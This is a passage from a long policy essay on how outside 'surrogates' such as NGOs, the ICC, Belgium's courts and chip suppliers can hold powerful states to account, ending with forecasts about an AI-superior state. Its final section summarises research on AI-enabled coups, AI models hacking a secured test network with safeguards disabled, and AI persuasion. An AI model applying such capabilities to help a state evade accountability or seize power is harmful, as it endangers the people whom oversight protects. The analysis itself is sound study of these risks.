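- The campaign that appeals to donors would prevent harm of 20 and bring in 20, so its total is 0.1 × 20 + 20 = 22.

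The surrogate chooses the campaign that does a fifth as much good, although it cares about the affected in both cases. If the affected could publicly disown the surrogate and cost it 10 in donations, the total for the donors' favourite would fall to 12, and the surrogate would choose the campaign the affected want. The affected do not need to fund the surrogate themselves, but donors have to hear their objection and take it seriously.

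This may describe the Congolese campaign fairly well. Rubenstein, drawing on the political scientist Séverine Autesserre, notes that Enough and Global Witness had financial and institutional incentives to believe that minerals were a main cause of the war. A story that connects a buyer's phone to a distant atrocity is easy to tell and gives the buyer something to do. Critics thought disputes over land and local power mattered more, but these are harder to explain and give the buyer nothing to do. The groups' incentives are a good reason to check their claims against those of people with less to gain, though they do not prove that the groups were wrong.

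Surrogates also rarely suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Michael Edwards, a writer on NGOs, made this point about the protests at the 1999 world trade talks in Seattle. If the protesters misjudged how trade rules would affect poor farmers, the farmers would suffer, possibly for generations. Markets don't correct careless campaigners the way they correct careless shopkeepers, because the people the campaigners harm were never their customers.

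Fear was part of the problem in Qinghai. A surrogate that can hear only from people brave enough to smuggle out a letter will learn only what the most determined opponents think. Those who were afraid to speak may have agreed with them, or may have wanted the clinics and the trade. In the Chagos case, the surrogate, Mauritius, drifted from the islanders' interests because it had a large stake of its own. It wanted the islanders to be able to return, but it also wanted sovereignty and money, and it could get both while giving up Diego Garcia to the Americans for a century.

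### Bad representatives or misused power?

Theorists disagree about what goes wrong when a surrogate misjudges the people it acts for. Many see the error as bad representation. Michael Saward treats representation as a claim someone makes to an audience, and asks whether the people concerned accept the claim. Laura Montanaro accepts that a self-appointed representative can be democratically legitimate if the people it affects can authorise it and hold it to account. By her standard, an organisation that in practice answers to its donors has the wrong constituency.

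Wendy Salkin puts more emphasis on the audience. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), she argues that a person can become a group's informal representative because others treat them as one, even if neither the person nor the group asked for it. The representative then has duties to the group, such as consulting it. If members of Congress treated Enough as the voice of Congolese miners, for example, Enough would have duties to the miners even if it didn't call itself their representative.

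Rubenstein argued in 2014 that it is a mistake to start by treating NGOs as representatives. An NGO criticised on those terms can reply that it was only offering expert advice, and the argument turns to what "representation" means. If an NGO counts as a representative whenever its audience sees it as one, it has no say in which standard others apply to it. Much of what NGOs do, such as funding local groups or changing who takes part in a debate, is not representation. Where local organisations could represent people better, an NGO should often step back instead of trying to represent those people as well as it can.

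She proposes to treat NGOs as holders of *quasi-governmental power*, meaning that they can influence the policies of institutions that coerce people. The main question is then whether they misuse it, and she describes four ways of doing so:

- *Undermining basic interests.* An NGO should not seriously damage the basic interests of any poor or marginalised person, and its work should do such groups more good than harm overall.
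- *Displacement.* It should avoid pushing aside the affected or representatives with a better claim to speak for them.
- *Keeping a capacity for arbitrary interference.* An NGO has this capacity when it could seriously affect people without anyone making it take their views into account. Even if it never does so, they have a reason to flatter it and avoid offending it.
- *"Low balling".* An NGO makes a weaker partner an offer that leaves the partner better off, but that the partner would have refused under fairer conditions.

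Rubenstein gives a possible example of low balling. Oxfam provided funding for a report on health care that it published jointly with three Ghanaian NGOs. If the Ghanaian NGOs accepted Oxfam's terms only because they could not pay for the research themselves, Oxfam took advantage of an injustice, even though it also helped them. Rubenstein does not claim that Oxfam did this. She asks NGOs to be wary of such offers but accepts that they are sometimes worth making.

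Her approach explains the Congolese case better than the language of representation does. Suppose Section 1502 had worked perfectly and no miner had lost a day's pay. If Enough and Global Witness had kept Congolese critics out of the discussion, they would still have displaced those critics, who would have missed a chance to gain experience and contacts in Washington. Kajemba's remark also makes sense as a response to power. People who are unhappy with an organisation but work with it because of its influence are treating it much as they would a government.

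Her test gives a less definite answer in Qinghai. The International Campaign for Tibet displaced hardly anyone, because the Chinese authorities allowed no independent local organisation for it to displace. Whether it undermined the settlers' basic interests depends on whether losing a promised escape from poverty counts as harm. Rubenstein's principle requires an NGO to count the net effects of its advocacy on poor people as well as the harm to individuals, so the Campaign should at least have considered the settlers. Its request mentions them often, mostly as a threat to the Tibetans and Mongols.

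The Chagos case supports the representation theorists. Rubenstein wrote about NGOs but suspected that some of her arguments apply to other actors, and parts of them do apply to Mauritius. A government that decides who may resettle and how to spend a trust fund has great scope to interfere arbitrarily, and a return to the outer islands looks like a low offer to people who have waited fifty years. But Dugasse and Pompe objected that Mauritius and Britain had settled the islanders' future without them. An account of misused power can include this complaint only by asking who was entitled to speak for the islanders, which is a question about representation.

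So neither approach can replace the other, because asking about power works better when a surrogate denies that it represents anyone, and asking about representation works better when it claims to represent the affected and they disagree. Both go further than fidelity, the test Rubenstein began with, because a surrogate might guess exactly what people want and still silence them.

### Staying out has costs too

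In later work, Rubenstein is less confident that outsiders can avoid these problems by using their power carefully. *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* starts from the principle that all and only the people whom a decision significantly affects should have influence over it. Many theorists conclude that NGOs should include affected people in their decisions. Rubenstein points out that "only" has the more radical implication that an NGO should have no influence over a decision that does not affect it.

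An organisation that took this seriously would face what she calls the *involvement/influence dilemma*. If it gets involved, it exerts influence that it has no democratic right to, but if it stays out, it may abandon people whom it or its donors helped to harm, or whom it is unusually able to help. Describing the work more modestly does not solve the problem. An NGO that only "amplifies" local voices still chooses which ones, and one that only funds local groups gives them a reason to adapt to its preferences.

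The dilemma is harder in some cases than in others. In Qinghai, people were afraid to complain, and if surrogates had stayed out, nobody would have complained for them. In Congo, there were already organisations that could speak openly, so the miners would still have had a voice if Enough and Global Witness had done less. A surrogate's influence is therefore easiest to justify where the people affected have the fewest alternatives, which is also where it is hardest to find out what they want.

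### Three remedies and how they would have worked

Rubenstein proposes that NGOs should answer to organisations that in turn answer to the people affected. She takes the idea from American groups such as Showing Up for Racial Justice, whose white members take direction from activists of colour who are themselves accountable to a group of people. The activists do not have to approve every action, but the members are expected to seek their views and take responsibility for mistakes.

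Section 1502 is a good test because eastern Congo had civil society groups that could have played this part. They worked on mining, and some of their leaders predicted the law's effects. If Enough and Global Witness had needed these groups' support before going to Congress, they would have heard that buyers might leave. They might then have asked for a slower start, or for help to keep legal mines in business while companies learned to check their suppliers.

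But someone would still have had to choose the Congolese groups. Kajemba conceded that these groups had problems of their own, and an American NGO could have picked the ones that agreed with it. Miners might have had little control over organisations based in the cities. Rubenstein admits that her remedy is indirect and cannot replace accountability to the people affected. In this case, her remedy would probably have improved the law considerably without making anyone properly accountable to the miners.

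The Inspection Panel recommended the simpler remedy of consulting people in a way that is safe for them. In Qinghai this would have meant anonymous surveys, interpreters from outside China, and interviews without officials in the room. The surveys would also have included the 2,411 herders whom the project had left out. The Panel's short visit suggests that people would then have given quite different answers.

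Safe consultation could have helped the settlers too, because an anonymous survey might have shown how many still wanted to move once they knew about the saline soil and the local opposition. The International Campaign for Tibet could also have learned from it whether the Mongol herders shared the views in its letters. However, the Bank needed China's permission to run such a survey, and the Campaign could not have run one at all. Even then, the survey would have made no difference unless the governments on the Board had used it. Those governments knew by the time of the vote that many herders had never been asked, and the loan still ended in a way that no herder had chosen.

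A stronger remedy would require surrogates to get the consent of the people affected before settling on their behalf. The UN committee's objection to the Chagos treaty and the demands of many islanders point toward such a requirement. A vote among Chagossians would have shown the governments how many supported Bancoult and how many his opponents, and would have given Mauritius more reason to press Britain about Diego Garcia.

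A Chagossian veto would also have raised the awkward questions of whether grandchildren born in England count as much as people whom Britain removed, and whether the islanders may choose between two sovereigns when international law favours one of them. A veto could even reward the original wrong, because if the Chagossians rejected the treaty, Britain would keep control of islands that the court had advised it to leave, and could cite their objection as a reason.

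Requiring consent on fewer matters would avoid most of this. Mauritius and Britain could settle sovereignty and let Chagossians vote on the matters that concern them most directly, such as who runs the trust fund and how resettlement works. Access to Diego Garcia would be harder to decide this way, because the United States would have to agree. Mauritius and Britain are still writing their plan, so they could include such a vote before the treaty takes effect.

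## How powerful states disable surrogates

A powerful state can stop a surrogate in at least four ways. It can threaten the surrogate's government into changing the law, punish the people who do the work, cut off their money or services, or close their sources of information. All of these make it harder for the surrogate to act, and some make it impossible. The Pentagon put similar pressure on Anthropic, but it was also a customer that wanted the company's product, whereas it needs nothing from most of the surrogates below.

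### Belgium's law and NATO's headquarters

For about a decade Belgium had the broadest universal jurisdiction law in the world. Parliament passed it in 1993 for war crimes and extended it in 1999 to genocide and crimes against humanity. The law required no link between the crime and Belgium, and it gave serving officials no immunity. Victims could open a case by complaining to an investigating judge, even if no prosecutor was willing to bring one.

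Belgium's universal jurisdiction law worked well against people whom no powerful state protected. In 2001 a Brussels court convicted four Rwandans over the 1994 genocide. Later complaints named more powerful people. Survivors of the 1982 massacre at the Sabra and Shatila camps in Beirut filed one against the Israeli prime minister, Ariel Sharon. In March 2003 Iraqi families filed one against former president George H. W. Bush and others over a 1991 air raid that killed hundreds of people in a Baghdad shelter. In May a lawyer filed one against General Tommy Franks, who had commanded that year's invasion of Iraq.

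Parliament had already weakened the law in April by letting the government pass cases to the defendant's own country, and the government quickly did so with the complaint against Franks. The United States wanted further changes. On 12 June Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, said at a NATO meeting in Brussels that American officials might be unable to visit Belgium. He added that the United States would oppose further spending on the alliance's new headquarters there until Belgium had dealt with the problem.

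Belgium repealed the law in early August. Its replacement generally requires that the suspect be Belgian or live in Belgium, or that the victim was Belgian or had lived there for at least three years at the time of the crime. If only the victim has such a link, the federal prosecutor decides whether to open a case. In September Belgium's highest court ended the cases against Bush and Sharon.

Rumsfeld's threat was one of several causes. Israel had recalled its ambassador, and political opponents had used the law to file a complaint against Belgium's own foreign minister. A law that lets anyone start a criminal case against any leader is open to abuse. But parliament had already tried a milder fix in April, and abandoned it within two months of the threat. The United States never had to carry out the threat, and NATO later moved into its new building in Brussels.

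The repeal hurt some victims more than others. A Belgian judge could continue investigating Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, because some of the complainants were Belgian and the inquiry was well advanced. The judge charged Habré in 2005, and a special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. Chad had waived Habré's immunity, so no government was threatening Belgium on his behalf.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

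On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14203*, which accuses the International Criminal Court (ICC) of "illegitimate and baseless actions" against the United States and Israel. The court had investigated American conduct in Afghanistan, and in November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

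The order lets the US government put foreigners who take part in such cases on the sanctions list it also uses for terrorists and drug traffickers. The government has used it in rounds:

| Date | Who was listed | Connection with the court |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan | Its chief prosecutor |
| June 2025 | Four judges | Rulings on Afghanistan or on the Israeli warrants |
| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese | UN expert on the Palestinian territories, who had urged prosecutions |
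| August 2025 | Judges Kimberly Prost and Nicolas Guillou, and both deputy prosecutors | Work on the same two investigations |
| September 2025 | Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights | NGOs that had supported the case against Israelis |
| December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin | Rejected an Israeli challenge on appeal |
| August 2026 | Tomoko Akane and Abdoulaye Seye | The court's president and a senior trial lawyer |
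| October 2026 | The court itself | |

Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) summarises the American fact sheet, whose total matches the 17 people and organisations listed before October. These 17 include surrogates at several stages of accountability. The NGOs gathered evidence, and the judges decided whether a case could go ahead. Albanese, as a UN expert, could only report and recommend.

In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to take the court apart "brick by brick, if necessary". Only the member states can dissolve the court, as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) points out, so the United States considered indirect measures. These included asking members to leave and pressuring countries that rely on American protection, according to the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio’s threat to dismantle the International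 Criminal Court is doomed to fail*. Rumsfeld used much the same method in 2003, but on far fewer governments.

### The American case against the court's jurisdiction

The United States objects that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and it has not joined the Rome Statute, which created the court. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) states that the country has never accepted the court's jurisdiction over US personnel. The United States also has its own courts and military justice system. Another argument is democratic, since Americans did not choose the court's judges and cannot remove them. An American soldier on trial in The Hague would have no more say over his judges than people in Hodeida have over the Pentagon.

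The court's reply relies on territory. As van den Berg (2026) explains in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, the court can try crimes that nationals of member states commit anywhere, and crimes that anyone commits on a member's territory. If an American robs a shop in Paris, a French court can try her without asking Washington. On this view, France and the other members have given the court part of a power they already had. The United States welcomed the court's 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin, although Russia is not a member either. That was under President Biden, but it makes it harder to present the objection as a settled American principle.

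The court's position seems stronger for ordinary soldiers than for leaders. It is disputed whether states can remove the immunity of a non-member's serving president by signing a treaty among themselves. Several diplomats from member states told van den Berg privately that the rules on such leaders could be clarified.

Even on the court's own reading of its jurisdiction, it has no obvious power over the attacks on Minab in Iran and Ras Isa in Yemen, because neither country is a member.

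### What the sanctions do to a judge

Listing someone freezes any property they have in the United States and bars Americans and American companies from dealing with them. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The order also bars the court's officials and their immediate families from entering the country, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*.

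The sanctions affect the judges mostly in Europe. Guillou, who is French, told Le Monde in November 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it. Prost, a Canadian, lost her credit cards. The United States had sanctioned her in 2025 for a 2020 ruling that allowed the Afghanistan investigation.

The Intercept reported that YouTube had deleted the channels of the three Palestinian NGOs, which held more than 700 videos. YouTube confirmed that it had acted because of the sanctions. Some of the videos documented alleged Israeli abuses, so the sanctions also removed information that other surrogates might have used.

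People who were never sanctioned changed their behaviour too. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that some NGOs had stopped working with the court, and that the leaders of one would not answer its emails. An American prosecutor who led the court's investigation in Darfur had to go to court for assurance that he could keep doing his job. The victims in Darfur had no part in the American or Israeli cases.

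Microsoft's role is disputed. The Associated Press reported that the company had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the time the sanctioned official was being disconnected. Khan lost his Microsoft email by both accounts, but it is unclear whether Microsoft cut him off or the court did so to protect everyone else's service.

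### How the court has adapted

To prepare for worse, the court paid salaries months in advance in 2025 in case it lost its bank, and it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. In September 2026 its member states moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions on officials and visa restrictions on some delegations and NGOs. Jimenez Martinez (2026) notes in *Governing Under Siege* that they also cut the meeting from 11 days to 8.

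On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the court as an institution. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that this cuts the court off from American banks, technology companies and the dollar, and gives Americans six months to end their business with it. Rubio said the purpose was "crippling its ability to operate against us". The Treasury issued licences for some dealings, including certain telecommunications and business software, pensions and matters concerning some detainees, according to Mr. Sanctions. These exceptions reduce the harm, but they also mean that a government the court might investigate decides which of the court's functions can continue.

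The European Union's main defence is its *blocking statute*, a 1996 law that lets it forbid European companies to obey particular foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to activate it before the American licence expires. Activating the statute would at least give a Dutch bank a legal reason to keep the court as a customer. But when the EU used it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, large European companies left Iran anyway, because they stood to lose more in America than they would pay in European fines.

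American judges have only sometimes protected surrogates from sanctions. One blocked the sanctions on Albanese in May 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Albanese Has Done Nothing More Than Speak!'*, 2026). An appeals court let them resume in June while her family's lawsuit continued (Israel National News, *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese*, 2026). In October another judge blocked ICC-related sanctions in a case about rights groups that assist the court (Arria, *Power & Pushback*, 2026). Three ICC judges are also suing (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

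On 7 December 2026 the court's 125 member states unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 of them, whose immediate priority is to get the sanctions lifted. Van den Berg (2026) reports in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* that the states did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political or military leaders. The sanctions on the institution are due to take full effect on 7 April 2027, and until then nobody can tell how well the court's preparations will work.

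### Why one state can do this cheaply

A French judge can lose a hotel booking in France because of an American sanctions list. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered an explanation in a 2019 article on what they call *weaponized interdependence*. They argue that the global networks for money and data grew around a few hubs, which most of the traffic has to pass through. People had expected global networks to spread power around, because everyone in them would depend on everyone else.

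Hubs grow because they save effort. If 100 banks all dealt with one another directly, they would need 4,950 relationships (100 × 99 / 2), whereas with a hub they need only 100. But whoever controls the hub can isolate a bank by closing one connection, instead of having to persuade 99 other banks to cut it off.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. In the *panopticon effect*, a state watches what passes through the hub, as the United States did after 2001 when it obtained records from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. In the *chokepoint effect*, a state denies someone access to the hub. To do either, a state needs legal power over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that power. The United States has both for dollar payments, which mostly clear through banks under American law. A 1977 emergency powers act lets the president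 impose sanctions without a new vote in Congress.

Sanctioning a person costs the American government little because it adds a name to a list, and private companies find the person's accounts, close them and pay the staff who do it. Foreign banks usually comply because they need dollars too. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions. Banks that fear a similar penalty have little reason to keep one sanctioned judge as a customer, even if European law allows it.

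The theory also explains why the court could replace office software more easily than payment systems. Open-source alternatives to the software exist, and most of the work happens inside one organisation, but a new payment system is useful only if landlords, airlines and witnesses' banks use it too. Farrell and Newman expect other states to look for ways around a hub if its owner uses it too often. The method may therefore weaken over time, though probably too slowly to help the judges listed so far.

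### When a government stops paying

Many surrogates depend on a powerful state for money. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, and by March it had cancelled 83% of programmes at USAID, the government's aid agency. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, found that Congress had set aside about $268 million for independent media abroad that year. In 2023 USAID had supported 707 news outlets outside government control.

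The damage to rights groups was severe. UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, surveyed 411 women's organisations in 44 crisis-hit places in spring 2025:

- 90% reported that aid cuts had affected their finances
- 72% had laid off staff
- 51% had suspended programmes
- 47% expected to close within six months if funding did not recover.

The survey also covered cuts by other donors. Organisations hoping for new money have some reason to present their prospects as bleak, so the layoffs and suspensions, which had already happened, are better evidence than the expected closures.

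Most of the groups affected by these cuts watched governments other than the American one, and the administration argued that the spending did not serve American interests, so the cuts were not mainly retaliation. The motive makes little difference to the people these groups helped. Groups that criticise Belarus or Myanmar can lose their investigators because of a decision in Washington that had nothing to do with either country.

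The State Department had paid a research lab at Yale University to trace Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken, but ended the funding in early 2025. After members of Congress protested, the department restored enough money for the lab to hand over its data. Private donors then kept the lab going, and that autumn it used satellite images to document mass killings in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Few small organisations in poorer countries have such donors.

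### Images and access

In April 2026 Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites photograph most of the earth's land every day, told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. The US government had asked for this. The company had already been delaying such images, first by four days and then by two weeks.

Such a limit has a good military reason, because Iran could use fresh images to see which of its missiles had hit an American base and to aim the next ones better. But this reason is much weaker for a two-month-old image than for an hour-old one. After two months, the aircraft and people have moved, but a bombed school is still there. An indefinite limit therefore goes further than the military reason requires.

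Investigators already had their images of Minab by then, but for later strikes they had to look for other suppliers. The EU publishes free images from its Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel covers 10 metres by 10, so a building 30 metres long is three pixels across, which may be enough to show that something burned but rarely enough to count craters. European and Asian companies sell sharper images, though they also have to consider what governments want.

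The Pentagon has also restricted reporters directly. In autumn 2025 it told them they could lose their passes as security risks if they sought information that officials had not authorised for release. On 15 October dozens of journalists, including some from Fox News and The New York Times, handed in their passes instead of accepting the rules. The Times sued that December. The reporters kept publishing, and the leaks about Minab came several months later, but they had lost the chance to meet officers in a corridor and hear that an official account was wrong before anyone had written it down.

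### Who backed down

| Surrogate or supplier | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Threat over NATO's headquarters | Repealed its law |
| International Criminal Court | Sanctions on its people, then on the institution | Changed suppliers, kept its cases and offered talks |
| Palestinian NGOs | Sanctions | Carried on, with fewer services |
| Other NGOs that had helped the court | Fear of sanctions | Some stopped and others sued |
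| Yale's lab | Loss of government money | Found private donors |
| Planet Labs | Government request | Complied |
| Pentagon reporters | New conditions for passes | Gave up the passes and kept reporting |

Belgium and Planet Labs, which gave way, both had major interests at risk besides accountability. Belgium hosted NATO's headquarters, and Planet Labs sells images to the American military. The court has no other interests to protect, and it would lose much of its purpose if it let a government choose which suspects it could investigate.

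But the court depends on banks, software companies and NGOs that do have other business, and the United States can frighten them one at a time into withdrawing, even if none of them thinks the court is wrong. The court could therefore refuse every American demand and still be unable to pay a witness's airfare.

It can also be hard to tell whether a surrogate has given way. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, over the Afghanistan investigation. President Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021. That September Khan announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the alleged American crimes lower priority. He cited limited resources and the scale of the other crimes, which were reasonable grounds, and nobody outside his office can know whether he also feared new sanctions. If so, the concession did little to protect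 him. The United States sanctioned him in 2025, and then sanctioned Prost for having allowed the investigation.

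## Which surrogates would keep leverage over an AI-superior state

No AI-superior state exists, so any claim about how one would behave is a forecast. The evidence comes from tests of current AI systems, today's supply chains, surveys and old treaties, and it supports some forecasts much better than others.

The two conditions used earlier show what a large lead in AI could change. In the original example, the chance of a sanction was 0.3, the state's loss was 400 and its gain from the abuse was 100, so it complied. Suppose, with numbers as invented as those were, that the lead lowers q to 0.2 and s to 150:

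q × s = 0.2 × 150 = 30

This falls far short of 100, so the state commits the abuse. The surrogate in the original example had reasons worth 50 and costs of 35, of which 20 was retaliation. If the retaliation it expects rises to 60:

w × h + b = 0.1 × 300 + 20 = 50

c + r = 15 + 60 = 75

The surrogate therefore stays out, and it has even less reason to act if it foresees that the state will not comply anyway.

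Either q or s would have to rise a great deal if the other stayed the same. With q at 0.2, the state's loss from a sanction would have to exceed 500. With s at 150, the chance of a sanction would have to exceed two thirds, which better investigation alone could not achieve if there were only an even chance that someone would punish the state once the facts were known.

The gain from an abuse, g, could change too. A state with very precise weapons may gain little by endangering civilians, and a very rich one may have less reason to exploit poor countries. If g fell to 25, even these weak surrogates would deter the abuse. But a state that far ahead might also want things that no state can take today, which could raise g.

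### What could move the numbers

The chance of a sanction could fall because fewer people would know what the state had done. Officials leaked the early findings about Minab, and sources inside Unit 8200 described its archive of phone calls. If AI systems selected the targets and wrote the assessments, fewer people could leak information or refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which studies advanced AI, similarly argues that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI that could replace them would remove this obstacle. The paper is about domestic coups, but a state also needs soldiers and officials to cooperate when it bombs a foreign port.

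AI could also make a state easier to investigate, because software can record everything it displayed and recommended, while a human analyst forgets. That would raise q only if someone outside the chain of command could read the records.

The sanction could shrink because the state would need other people less. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that citizens have bargaining power because rulers cannot run an economy or an army without them. They compare a state that lives on AI income to an oil state, which can neglect its people because it does not depend on taxing their work. Foreigners would lose bargaining power in the same way if the state no longer needed their labour, their markets or the bases their governments host. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so the effect may depend on the institutions a country has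 when the income arrives.

The best evidence on retaliation concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the newer model's median run at 15.4 hours and $168. The models had some advantages over a real attacker, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access.

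Few human rights groups protect their networks as well as AISI protected this one. A state with such models could plausibly break into many of these groups' networks at once and read the names of their sources. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses, but a small organisation would still need staff to fix them.

### Can a state talk its way out?

A state might also use AI to turn the public against surrogates or their findings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models, laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters could change people's views on British policy. The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. They lost their advantage when they had to write as slowly and briefly as people do, which suggests that the advantage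 came from the amount of information they supplied.

Two of these findings would help a government with something to hide. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The models' advantage was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, and most American voters know little about, for example, a port in Yemen.

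However, among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. Persuasion may also be much less effective when nobody has agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

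Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's persuasiveness in studies has carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be much harder to achieve. So persuasion is a weaker reason than hacking to expect r to rise. But the eight-week result may not apply to a distant atrocity, because people cannot check it, whereas they have their own opinions about taxes and prices.

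Surrogates can use persuasive AI too. In the last of Hackenburg's experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation months later, but an NGO that can raise money this cheaply has a larger b.

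### How long a lead might last

All this matters much less if no state gets far ahead for long. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

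In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt. They expect AI to change economies over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. If so, a state's lead in AI research would not quickly give it more power.

But a lead of a few months can become more valuable as progress accelerates. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with one always a year behind. If they grow by 3% a year, the leader is 3% larger. If growth rises to 100% a year, the leader is twice as large, although the delay is still a year. Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that accelerating growth could therefore let one country produce most of the world's output. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has seen an economy grow like that, and the argument assumes that the laggard cannot catch up by copying or buying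 what the leader has.

The forecasts that follow assume that the sceptics are wrong and one state does get far ahead.

### A ranking by what the state would still need

| Surrogate, from most leverage to least | What the state or its leaders would still need | What could end that need | Would it act for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own courts and legislators | Orders and budgets that officials accept as lawful | AI systems that obey the leaders alone | Sometimes, if the law gives foreigners a claim |
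| The state's own voters | Re-election | Rigged or cancelled elections | Rarely, if it costs them much |
| Makers of chips and chip-making tools | New chips and spare parts | Factories at home, or pressure on the makers | Unlikely, on their record |
| Staff of AI companies | Research and maintenance | AI that does their work | A minority has tried |
| Nuclear-armed rivals | Restraint | Weapons or defences that disarm them | Hardly ever |
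| Coalitions of middle powers | Markets, bases and sites for data centres | Growth at home, or separate deals with members | Sometimes, if they share the cost |
| NGOs, journalists and foreign courts | A good name and business abroad | Indifference to both | Often |

The table's order is a forecast for a democracy with working courts, such as the United States. In a one-party state such as China, the top two rows would fall to the bottom. The surrogates with the most leverage are usually not the most willing to use it for outsiders, so a highly ranked surrogate may not help them much.

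### Chips and the machines that make them

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. *The Countries Behind AI's Chokepoints* lists American chip designers, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, South Korean memory makers, and Japanese suppliers of materials and equipment. An unsigned market analysis, closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), puts South Korea's share of the fast memory in AI chips at about 88% and Japan's share of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking, above 90%.

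The hardest supplier to replace is probably the Dutch company ASML. It is the only seller of machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and its newest model costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

ASML's history and China's efforts to build its own EUV machines give some idea of how long replacement takes. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML had early EUV machines in 2006, but its customers did not start commercial production with them until 2019. In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind, but an industry analyst predicted in March 2026 that China would have early EUV machines by 2030. Reuters has reported that a Chinese team completed a prototype in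 2025 and that the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. A state with much better AI might be faster still, but it would have to build and test precise mirrors and light sources, and software can speed up that work only so much.

In the earlier formula for a refusal, s is the smaller of v × t + k and m. Suppose new machines are worth 20 a month to the state (v), it needs 120 months to replace them (t), and k is 30. Replacing the supplier would cost 20 × 120 + 30 = 2,430. But if the state can force the supplier to continue at a cost of 200 (m), s is only 200. The leverage from ASML's long head start is therefore limited by the Netherlands' ability to resist pressure.

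The Netherlands' ability to use ASML as leverage against the United States is doubtful. From 2022 to 2024, the United States negotiated with the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China, and the Dutch government restricted the exports. So far, the Netherlands has not used ASML's position against the United States. ASML also makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California, so the American government could retaliate by cutting off the supply. *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that nobody has empirically tested how far middle powers can exploit such positions.

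A refusal would also take effect slowly. The state's existing chips would keep running, and its factories would keep making more until their machines needed parts or repairs, so during a short war v might be close to zero.

Suppliers sometimes get very powerful states to change policy. The United States relies heavily on China for rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons (Modern Diplomacy, *The Tech Cold War*, 2026). In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on exporting them. Within a month it had suspended the controls for a year, in exchange for the United States lowering a tariff and suspending export restrictions of its own. This is good evidence that suppliers have leverage, but China used it to benefit its own trade.

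If the AI-superior state were China, ASML would have less left to threaten, because it already cannot sell China its best machines.

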